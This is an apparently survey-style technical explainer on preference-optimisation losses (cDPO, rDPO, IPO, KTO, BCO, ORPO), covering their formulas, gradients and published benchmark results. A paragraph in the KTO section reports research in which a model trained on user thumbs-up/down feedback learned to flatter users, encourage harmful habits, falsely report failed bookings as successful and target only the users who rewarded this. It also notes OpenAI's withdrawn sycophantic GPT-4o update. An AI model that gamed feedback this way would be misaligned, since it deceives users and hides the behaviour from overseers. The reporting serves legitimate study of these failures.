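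cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · L + ε · L′

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) · L − ε · L′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

The formulas for cDPO and rDPO differ in a sign and a divisor and are easily confused. For example, *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) prints cDPO's formula under the name rDPO.

cDPO corrects overconfidence. It trains the policy to predict the recorded preference with probability 1 − ε instead of certainty, which gives each pair a finite target of log( (1 − ε)/ε ) / β. With β = 0.1, the target is 22 at ε = 0.1 and 4.1 at ε = 0.4. IPO's target of 5 is what cDPO would use at ε ≈ 0.38, so IPO resembles cDPO with a very pessimistic view of the labels.

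rDPO corrects the bias that flips introduce. Averaged over random flips, the L′ terms cancel and exactly the DPO loss on the true labels remains. That cancellation happens across many pairs, and on a single pair rDPO is more aggressive than DPO. At ε = 0.1 the gradient weight on the example pair is 0.40 for DPO, 0.30 for cDPO and 0.525 for rDPO. Since rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125 at this ε, it keeps widening the margin and offers no protection against the infinite gap. It also needs more data. Under the simplifying assumptions of Chowdhury and colleagues, the requirement grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.6 at 10% flips and 25 at 40%.

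When applied to IPO, the same corrections only change its target. Expanding the squares shows that the robust version raises the target from 5 to 6.25 at ε = 0.1. Smoothing the labels, which *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls conservative IPO, lowers it to 4. Allowing for a uniform flip rate in IPO is therefore equivalent to choosing another β.

### Is IPO more robust to wrong labels?

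IPO bounds the target margin but not the gradient towards it. This undermines the argument in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that IPO is robust to noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has only bounded influence. Suppose the policy has rightly learned to favour one response and then meets a pair with the wrong label, on which its relative margin is −4. IPO's gradient is proportional to the distance from the target margin of 5, so it is nine times as large for this pair as for a correctly labelled pair at +4. Under DPO the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, a ratio of only 1.5. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves a related result, that a flipped pair's influence on an IPO-trained policy can grow without bound.

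Which effect matters more probably depends on the length of training. If the network eventually memorises every pair, mislabelled pairs would do less damage with IPO because their margins would stop at 5 in the wrong direction. Earlier in training, while correct and incorrect labels still conflict, IPO gives the incorrect ones more weight.

In the one direct test for which results are at hand, IPO did worse than DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, after flipping each label with a probability of 40%. A sentiment classifier scored the results:

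| Method | After 200 steps | After 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

IPO was steadier than DPO but ended lower, and it was almost indistinguishable from cDPO, as expected from their similar targets. rDPO lost nothing, but the flips were exactly the kind it assumes, and a single easy task is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

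Larger tests from 2026 omit IPO but show how the explicit corrections fare. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and told cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They also tested two methods that estimate the reliability of each label from the policy's own margins: PLC-DPO, by Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, and their own RW-DPO. A reward model compared the answers with those of DPO trained on unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good:

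| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss and cDPO made matters worse. The two newer methods held up well, but perhaps not because they found the wrong labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly, so that flipped pairs received no more than their share. RW-DPO did target flipped pairs at about twice the rate of chance, yet at least half of the labels it flagged were correct.

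Having only one judgement per pair limits any such detection. Luo and colleagues calculate the error of an ideal detector that knows the true preferences, assuming a label is as likely to be flipped as correct. On a pair where judges would split 60 to 40, this detector would be wrong 40% of the time.

cDPO does no better when nobody has added noise. Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO on three models trained on unaltered UltraFeedback data. On AlpacaEval 2 prompts, it won only 45% to 46% of the comparisons. *RE-PO* (2025), which also estimates label reliability pair by pair, found that its correction generally matched or improved on the standard versions of several losses, including IPO. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 41.3% for label smoothing and 37.3% for rDPO.

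Real labelling errors are also unlikely to be random. A judge may consistently favour longer answers, for instance. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested label flips that depended on answer length. When these flips affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy data, was less accurate than plain DPO.

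## How does KTO learn from good/bad labels without pairs?

DPO and IPO need two responses to the same prompt, but most feedback on a deployed model is a label on a single response. A user clicks thumbs-down on one answer without seeing an alternative, a program passes or fails its tests, or a moderation filter flags a message or lets it through. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) notes that the free feedback model providers receive generally consists of such labels.

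Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), compares each response with a baseline that estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. Training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely, but the failure of the "unlikelihood" loss in the DPO paper suggests that these updates must ease off at some point. In DPO, that point depends on the gap between two responses. KTO uses the baseline instead because its responses are not paired.

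### What KTO borrows from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. Its value function gives the subjective value of an outcome z, such as a sum of money:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains, and v(z) = −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

People judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point z₀ (unrelated to the reference policy), for instance what they already have. Their sensitivity diminishes with distance, so winning $200 is only about 1.8 times as good as winning $100. They are also loss-averse, counting a loss 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. With these figures, which are medians from experiments, a coin flip that could lose $100 would have to offer a win of about $250 to be worth taking. This calculation leaves out a separate part of the theory, which describes how people misjudge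 probabilities.

Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the money with the log-ratio and define a class of "human-aware losses", or HALOs. A loss belongs to the class if it scores each response by its log-ratio minus an expected log-ratio, passes the difference through a function that never decreases, and averages the results with suitable weights. DPO, in which the rejected response supplies the expectation, is a HALO, and so is PPO's clipped objective. SLiC-HF is not, and neither is conditional SFT, which marks training responses as good or bad and later prompts the model for a good one. The definition is loose because it doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity.

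The researchers compared two HALOs with SLiC and conditional SFT on seven models. The HALOs did at least as well at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The comparison can't show that being a HALO caused the gap, because it included only two methods of each kind and they also differ in other ways.

One of the HALOs was an offline version of PPO that trained on existing responses, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B, though it was sensitive to its settings. This suggested that good/bad labels carry much of the information that training needs, and KTO was an attempt to use them more stably.

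### The loss, piece by piece

KTO starts with r, the log-ratio of a single response. It subtracts the baseline z₀, multiplies by β and applies the logistic function:

v = λ_D · σ( β(r − z₀) ) for a desirable response

v = λ_U · σ( β(z₀ − r) ) for an undesirable response

loss = λ − v, where λ is whichever of the two weights applies

KTO uses a logistic function in place of the powers in the original value function because the powers made training numerically unstable. The logistic function flattens out in both directions. A larger β makes it flatten sooner, which has much the same effect as a larger β in DPO.

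The example pair now becomes two separate training examples. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 0.5 and both weights equal to 1:

- The chosen response has a log-ratio of +1, which is 0.5 above the baseline. Its value is σ(0.05), or about 0.51, and its loss is 0.49.
- The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, which is 3.5 below the baseline. Its value is σ(0.35), or about 0.59, and its loss is 0.41.

Neither calculation uses the other response, so the two could sit in different batches, or one could be missing.

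The gradient raises the log-probability of a desirable response and lowers that of an undesirable one, with a strength of λ · β · σ(1 − σ). DPO's strength is β times the chance it gives to the wrong choice. The table leaves out β and the class weights. "Distance" means how far a response is on the correct side of KTO's baseline or, for DPO, the relative margin:

| Distance | KTO's gradient weight | DPO's gradient weight |
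|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −4 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO and KTO both give little gradient weight to examples that the policy already gets right by a wide margin. DPO gives the most weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, whereas KTO gives them almost none. KTO's weight also never exceeds 0.25, which may be one reason why it usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's.

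The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight when avoiding bad output matters most, as in reducing toxicity.

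### Estimating the baseline

In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference on a given prompt. Measuring it would require fresh samples from the policy, which direct methods are meant to avoid. KTO instead reuses the responses in its current small batch. It matches the first prompt with the second response, the second prompt with the third response and so on, then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched combinations. If a batch had four combinations with log-ratios of 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3, the baseline for the whole batch would be 0.5. KTO replaces a negative average with zero, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

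The correctly matched responses would make a poor baseline because people often selected them for being unusually good or bad, so their log-ratios tend to be extreme. The mismatched responses still give a biased estimate and require an extra forward pass. If the policy has already had SFT on the same desirable examples, the estimate soon approaches zero, and the trainer can skip this pass by fixing z₀ at 0.

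The trainer treats z₀ as a constant when computing gradients, which Ethayarajh and colleagues found more stable. Otherwise, an update could reduce the loss on a desirable response by changing the probabilities of answers paired with the wrong prompts.

Because z₀ is held constant during each update, the baseline affects only how hard the update pushes desirable responses up and undesirable ones down. The researchers' intuition is that if the policy raises a desirable response in a crude way that raises many others too, z₀ also rises and the policy makes no progress. That is true of the loss value, but the update still pushes the desirable response up.

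### The experiments of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters on three public preference datasets. They split each pair into a desirable and an undesirable example, which is crude because the rejected response may be good. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with responses from the datasets. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

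Further tests removed the pairing. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and kept only one response per prompt for one of the KTO runs:

| Training | Win rate against the dataset's responses |
|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% |
| KTO, all responses | 65.2% |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 63.1% |

The one-response run used 72% less data than the full run. Human raters saw a wider gap between full KTO and DPO, with KTO at 73% and DPO at 62% over 214 comparisons each.

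In a test of imbalanced data, KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B after up to 90% of the desirable examples were discarded and their weight, λ_D, was raised to compensate. However, DPO was a weak baseline here, because preference training of any kind had added almost nothing to SFT for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

KTO could also do without SFT on the larger Llama models. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO alone was competitive with SFT followed by KTO, whereas DPO without SFT produced long, rambling answers and invented whole conversations. Skipping SFT isn't always free, though. In the paper's recommended settings for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, KTO alone scored 20% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, against 32% with SFT first. (The two runs used different values of β.)

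The most striking result came from training Zephyr's SFT version, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. Its GSM8K accuracy was 39% before preference training, 40% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. All the GSM8K scores in this comparison are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. KTO's lead over DPO would then be 27 questions, too many to explain by sampling chance. KTO did worse on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31 against about 36 for both DPO and the SFT model.

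### Noise, disagreement and hard examples

Ethayarajh and colleagues expect KTO to do better than DPO when preferences are noisy or contradictory, and worse when they are clean. KTO learns very little from a desirable response far below the baseline. This helps if the response is mislabelled, but the response may instead be a good answer that is hard for the policy to produce. A smaller β and more passes over the data reduce the risk of failing to learn from such answers. A response 40 below the baseline has a gradient weight of 0.24 at β = 0.01, compared with 0.02 at β = 0.1.

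The argument about noise has a simple mathematical basis. When both class weights are 1 and z₀ is fixed, the loss on a response under one label and its loss under the other add up to 1. If random errors flip a fraction ε of the labels, the expected loss becomes

(1 − ε) · loss + ε · (1 − loss) = (1 − 2ε) · loss + ε

The label errors shrink the loss but leave its minimum in the same place. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proved a similar tolerance for ordinary classifiers trained with a symmetric loss like this one. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) extends the result to preference pairs, even when errors in the two directions occur at different rates. DPO's loss isn't symmetric, so rDPO has to add a correction. But even with KTO, flipping 40% of the labels reduces the useful part of the loss to a fifth of its original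 size.

The same symmetry makes KTO follow the majority. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) shows that the loss is lowest when the prediction is entirely on the more common label. Suppose judges prefer response A to response B 52% of the time, and each judgement becomes one good and one bad label. KTO keeps raising A's probability and lowering B's, as it would if the judges were unanimous, but 25 times more weakly. DPO instead stops at a finite margin, which would leave the less popular response more probable in the pessimistic example pair.

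Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as an advantage of KTO in the worst case. However, their theorem compares DPO's final policy with the direction of a KTO update, and DPO's first updates favour the majority too. They acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. The 48% who preferred B affect only how fast KTO moves towards the majority's choice.

Experiments by other groups don't clearly support the prediction. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) trained models on Anthropic's human comparisons, the kind of noisy data on which KTO should excel. KTO improved the win rate only about half as much as DPO. The researchers used one learning rate for both methods, which may have hurt KTO's results, although Ethayarajh and colleagues did the same in their comparisons.

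In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled programs by running tests, which should produce cleaner labels and favour DPO. KTO and DPO performed almost equally well. On BigCodeBench Hard, which has 148 programming tasks, KTO solved one more task than DPO with two of the three models and the same number with the third. Neither group varied the amount of label noise, so both studies test its effect only indirectly.

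### What a single label cannot show

Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to it are compared, as Z(x) does in DPO's derivation, but it doesn't cancel when each response is labelled separately. Suppose a chatbot writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up labels will come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down labels mostly from coding prompts. Training then lowers the probability of most of the code in the data without showing the model what better code looks like. KTO's baseline can't correct for this because it is one number for the whole batch.

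Jung and colleagues reproduced the problem with StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. They took most of the good examples from one task and most of the bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the training set came from prompts with both kinds of label, the model performed worse after KTO than after SFT alone on the task that supplied most of the bad examples. In simulations of user feedback, KTO also failed to improve StableLM-2 on two of three datasets.

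Their alternative, binary classifier optimisation (BCO), gives more weight to bad examples whose prompts resemble those of the good ones. It stayed above the SFT model in the same test. BCO treats learning from clicks as ordinary classification, with β times the log-ratio as the score for "good". Before the reweighting, its loss is always larger than the DPO loss on the corresponding pairs, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The bound is loose on the example pair, where the classification loss is about 1.20 and the DPO loss is 0.51. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) explains that this guarantee doesn't cover KTO, because KTO's loss has no logarithm.

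Clicks can also reward bad behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, which probably contributed. That update used reinforcement learning, but Williams and colleagues found worse behaviour with KTO. Within a few rounds of training on good/bad labels from simulated users, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was encouraging harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A different training method gave similar results in preliminary tests, and the researchers attribute the behaviour more to the feedback than to the loss.

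### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Automatic checks avoid some of these problems because flattery can't change whether a program passes its tests. They can also label parts of a response. *Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied KTO's loss to the final answers of mathematics problems and to each step of the reasoning. A rule checked the answers, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the steps. Over several rounds of training on new solutions, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 53.4% to 63.2%.

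Nechnech and colleagues applied the idea to code by dividing programs into functions, testing each function separately and giving each its own label. The labels helped locate faults: replacing functions that had failed their tests repaired 75% of faulty programs, compared with 33% for functions picked at random. Models trained on these labels solved only one or two more BigCodeBench Hard tasks than models trained with ordinary KTO, although the lead held over three random seeds. Training on labels from an AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, gave worse results than training on labels from the tests. The judge agreed with the tests on 94% of failing functions but only 52% of passing ones.

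Researchers have also applied KTO to factual accuracy in reasoning models (*MR-Align*, 2025), to individual tokens in speech synthesis (*Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, 2025) and to query suggestions in assistants that run on a phone or other device (*ToolRec*, 2026). *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) adapts KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it token by token. An AI judge preferred the trained model to the original in 62% to 66% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

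### Does prospect theory explain the results?

Prospect theory clearly inspired the formula, but there is much weaker evidence that KTO works because it mirrors human psychology. The evidence is weakest for loss aversion. Roitman writes that a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up, yet gives equal default weights. The recommended range even favours gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried giving undesirable examples twice the weight of desirable ones, close to the human loss-aversion figure of 2.25. Accuracy fell from 53% to 31% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 53.5% to 47% on GSM8K. The weights also don't quite correspond to loss aversion, because they depend on a response's label and not on whether it is above or below the baseline.

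Some evidence supports the baseline. Fixing it at zero lowered scores by 4 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, although 4 points would be only eight questions in a sample of 200. But a baseline is useful even without a psychological justification. Jindal and colleagues replaced the mismatched pairs with the batch's average log-ratio, a standard way to reduce random variation in the gradient.

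Diminishing sensitivity has the best evidence. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the logistic function with its logarithm, which still makes large updates on badly wrong examples as DPO does, GSM8K accuracy fell to 42.5%, close to DPO's 40%. Most of KTO's lead on that test seems to come from the shape of the curve. This shape makes KTO more tolerant of label errors, which could explain the benefit just as well as a resemblance to human judgement.

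The KTO researchers write that people almost certainly value text differently from money. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), a follow-up by two of them and a colleague, adds prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities, which KTO leaves out. It also says there is no guarantee that the theory carries over to generated text.

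## Can supervised fine-tuning and preference training be merged, as ORPO does?

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage and needs no reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a side effect of SFT. When they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from Anthropic's human comparisons, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and the rejected responses sometimes became more probable than the chosen ones.

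The SFT loss has no term for any response other than the example. A rejected response usually has the same topic and format as the chosen one, and often shares much of its wording, so training on the chosen response tends to make the rejected one more probable too. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected response during SFT.

### The loss

ORPO works with a length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

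P(y | x) = exp( log π(y | x) / number of tokens )

The odds of a response are P / (1 − P), and the loss on one pair is

loss = −log P(chosen) + λ · [ −log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) ) ]

The first part is the ordinary SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second, the preference term, has the same form as a reward model's loss, with log-odds in place of rewards. The weight λ (lambda) scales the preference term. Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral-7B, 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters).

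For the example pair, the calculation runs as follows:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −43 |
| Average per token | −2.05 | −2.15 |
| P | 12.9% | 11.6% |
| Odds | 0.148 | 0.132 |

The log of the odds ratio is about 0.11, so the preference term is −log σ(0.11), or about 0.64. The SFT term is 2.05. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is about 2.11. The loss doesn't use the reference's log-probabilities of −42 and −40, so it doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the reference.

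Because ORPO computes odds from a length-normalised probability, odds of k don't mean that the model is k times as likely to produce the response as not to, as Hong and colleagues interpret them. The chosen response has a length-normalised probability of 12.9%, but the policy's actual chance of writing it is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The normalisation is still essential, because without it 1 − P would be almost exactly 1 for any response of normal length, and the odds ratio would be almost equal to the plain probability ratio.

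### How hard each part pushes

The gradient of the preference term is

gradient = −δ · [ ∇ log P(chosen) / (1 − P(chosen)) − ∇ log P(rejected) / (1 − P(rejected)) ]

where δ = 1 / (1 + odds ratio). (The original paper omits the leading minus sign.) The factor δ resembles DPO's gradient weight. It is one half when the two responses have equal odds, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. DPO's weight is one half when the policy's margin equals the reference's, so on a pessimistic pair the two methods start from different places.

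Dividing by 1 − P strengthens the push most on responses that are already probable. The multiplier is about 1.15 at P = 13% and 10 at P = 90%. Hong and colleagues describe this as a boost for improbable responses, but their formula boosts probable ones more.

For the example pair, δ is 0.47. The preference term raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a strength of 0.54 and lowers the rejected response's with a strength of 0.53, before multiplying by λ. The SFT term always raises the chosen response's with a strength of 1. At λ = 0.1, the upward push on the chosen response is therefore about 20 times the downward push on the rejected one, so ORPO with a small λ is mostly SFT with a mild correction. At λ = 1, the upward push is still about three times as strong as the downward push.

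Training runs on Mistral-7B fit this account at low λ. With λ = 0.1, the chosen responses became more probable, the rejected ones did not become less probable, and the two probabilities stayed close. With λ = 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less. With λ = 1, both became less probable while the gap between them widened. The pair-by-pair arithmetic would not predict this last result, because it leaves out how an update to one response changes the probabilities of others.

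Hong and colleagues also compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.1 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks that GPT-4 grades. The larger value gave worse results in mathematics, reasoning and extraction, but better results in role-play and the humanities. These differences are only weak evidence, because the 80 tasks are spread over eight categories.

### Why odds and not probabilities?

A simpler preference term would use the log of P(chosen) / P(rejected), but Hong and colleagues argue that this would suppress rejected responses too strongly during SFT. They drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities at random between 0 and 1 and plotted the log of the probability ratio and the log of the odds ratio for each pair. The log odds ratios were spread about 1.8 times as widely. With the odds ratio, a moderate difference in probability is therefore enough to lower the loss, whereas the probability ratio requires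 a more extreme difference. Pushing the probabilities that far apart may harm a model that is still learning the basic style of the task, because the rejected responses contain many tokens it needs.

*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* compares training with the probability ratio and the odds ratio under the same settings. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4 per token, which corresponds to a probability under 2%. With the odds ratio, it fell that low only after the model had begun to overfit.

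Using odds instead of probabilities matters more when the model is confident. If the two values of P are 90% and 80%, the log-odds ratio is 0.81 and the log-probability ratio is only 0.12. For the example pair, the figures are 0.114 and 0.100. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that for small gaps, ORPO's preference term is close to a length-normalised DPO loss with no reference and a β of 1 / (1 − P(rejected)). That β would be 1.13 for the example pair, so for responses like these, using odds only slightly rescales the log-probability ratio.

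### What one stage saves

ORPO needs half as many forward passes per pair as DPO and usually half as many models in memory, but the practical savings in time and memory are smaller. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that their method, which also has no reference model, took about 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory than a standard DPO implementation on Llama-3-8B. They add that DPO could match that memory use if the code ran the reference model separately from the training step.

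Roitman puts the memory saving at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. That is the size of a second copy of the weights, only a small part of the memory that full training needs. When training changes only small add-on weights, as in LoRA, there may be no second copy to remove, because switching off the add-ons recovers the starting model.

ORPO also removes the separate SFT stage. A developer with preference pairs and an untuned base model can train a usable assistant in one run, with one set of settings to choose.

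### The results of 2024

Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback and reported raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, without the correction for length:

| Base model | Trained with ORPO | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.4% | 0.8% (SFT, then DPO) |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 5.0% (Meta's own chat version) |
| Mistral-7B | 12.2% | 11.0% (Zephyr-Beta, which used SFT and DPO) |

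These figures helped to make ORPO popular, but they are weak evidence on whether merging the stages is a good idea. The Llama-2 and Mistral rows compare whole recipes that used different data. The Mistral model in the table was also trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, and it scored 11.3% when trained on the original version. Each of these scores has a standard error of about one point.

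Only the Phi-2 row compares ORPO with a DPO model that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, and that baseline was weak. They fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) searched over both settings for four combinations of model and task in chat and summarisation. Their best learning rates for DPO were 5 to 17 times lower, and their best values of β ranged from 0.003 to 0.05. These numbers may not carry over exactly because the models were different, but Hong and colleagues' DPO run probably took steps that were far too large. When Hong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with SFT and then DPO, the outputs were too poor to evaluate. They counted this in ORPO's favour, but a broken baseline is the more likely explanation.

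Their other comparison used OPT models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a reward model as the judge. On Anthropic's data, ORPO won 42% of comparisons with DPO at the smallest size, 49% at the middle size and 71% at the largest. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 49%, 51% and 58%. Hong and colleagues saw a trend in favour of ORPO as models grow. However, they allowed ORPO up to ten passes over the data and DPO only three, and they again did not tune DPO.

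One drawback the paper found is that Phi-2's answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after SFT and DPO, although its answers to different prompts were more varied.

### Separating the stages again

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the merger directly. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training, so that no method saw extra data. The one-stage runs could make two passes over the data, which roughly matched the budget of the two-stage runs. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each method, and λ for the one-stage runs. SFT alone scored 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, with the correction for length. The other results were:

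| Starting point | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | ORPO with both terms | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT model | ORPO with both terms | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT model | ORPO's preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Moving SFT into a separate stage raised ORPO's score by more than nine points, bringing it level with DPO's. The standard error was below one point.

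The learning rate may explain this, but it can only be part of the reason. The best one-stage run used 10⁻⁵, and the best run with the preference term alone used a rate 20 times lower. Teaching a base model to answer questions seems to need larger steps than refining its preferences, and with a merged loss both have to use the same steps. However, the run in the second row of the table also had a separate SFT stage and a low learning rate, and it did no better than the one-stage run. It differed from the run in the third row only in keeping the SFT term, so the term seems to hinder preference training.

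Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) shows the same pattern more weakly. Like ORPO, it merges the two stages and uses odds, but it scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. It reached 14.5% when trained in one stage and 16.4% when trained after SFT with its preference term alone, but only 11.4% when the SFT term was kept.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect with another loss. Adding an SFT term to a length-normalised version of DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score from 44.3% to 39.9%, although the drop was only about one point when Llama-3-70B was the judge. When they compared methods after one pass over the data, full ORPO scored 22.9%, the same as before training, while DPO scored 38.0%.

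### Why the SFT term is partly redundant

Gorbatovski and colleagues expected the separation to help because ORPO's preference term already contains an SFT loss. Write P_c and P_r for the length-normalised probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The logistic function of a log-odds ratio simplifies to

σ( log odds ratio ) = P_c (1 − P_r) / [ P_c (1 − P_r) + P_r (1 − P_c) ]

Taking the negative logarithm splits the preference term into three parts:

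preference term = −log P_c − log(1 − P_r) + log[ P_c (1 − P_r) + P_r (1 − P_c) ]

The first part is exactly the SFT loss, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected response. Together they make up ASFT's preference term, so the SFT loss has a weight of 1 + λ in the full ORPO loss.

The third part complicates this reading because it partly cancels the first. On the example pair, the three parts are 2.05, 0.12 and −1.54, which add up to the 0.64 calculated earlier. The first part alone would push the chosen response up with a strength of 1, and the third reduces that by 0.46. The remaining push also weakens as the odds ratio grows, whereas a true SFT term keeps its full strength however far ahead the chosen response is. The algebra gives a reason to suspect that the extra SFT term is unnecessary after SFT, and the experiment shows that it does harm.

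### Adding a temperature, and a trap in the names

Used on its own, ORPO's preference term has no setting like DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds ratio by β before applying the logistic function, so β = 1 recovers the original term. Tuning β raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by another 3.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and its win rate on Reddit summaries by 7 points on a 3-billion-parameter model. The best values for chat and summarisation lay between 0.2 and 0.7. A β below 1 makes updates weaker at first, but they shrink more slowly as the log-odds ratio grows. At a ratio of 4, for instance, the update is about three times as strong with β = 0.5 as with β = 1.

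This β only sets how large a gap counts as enough, since there is no reference to keep the policy close to. The researchers also found no consistent difference in quality between losses based on odds and losses based on DPO's log-ratios. ORPO's use of odds, its most distinctive feature, therefore seems to matter less than whether SFT is a separate stage.

Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some code uses the name "beta" for ORPO's λ. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, also write it as β in their table of formulas. Raising ORPO's λ gives preferences more weight relative to SFT, whereas raising DPO's β usually keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Someone who copies β = 0.1 from a DPO configuration into ORPO code that uses this name would get a run that is almost entirely SFT.

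### When one stage may still be worth it

SFT can work well with little data, which weakens the case for merging it with preference training. When Gorbatovski and colleagues varied how much they used of an SFT set of about 208,000 conversations, 5% to 10% (at most about 21,000 examples) was enough for the methods they tested to reach at least 95% of their full-data scores.

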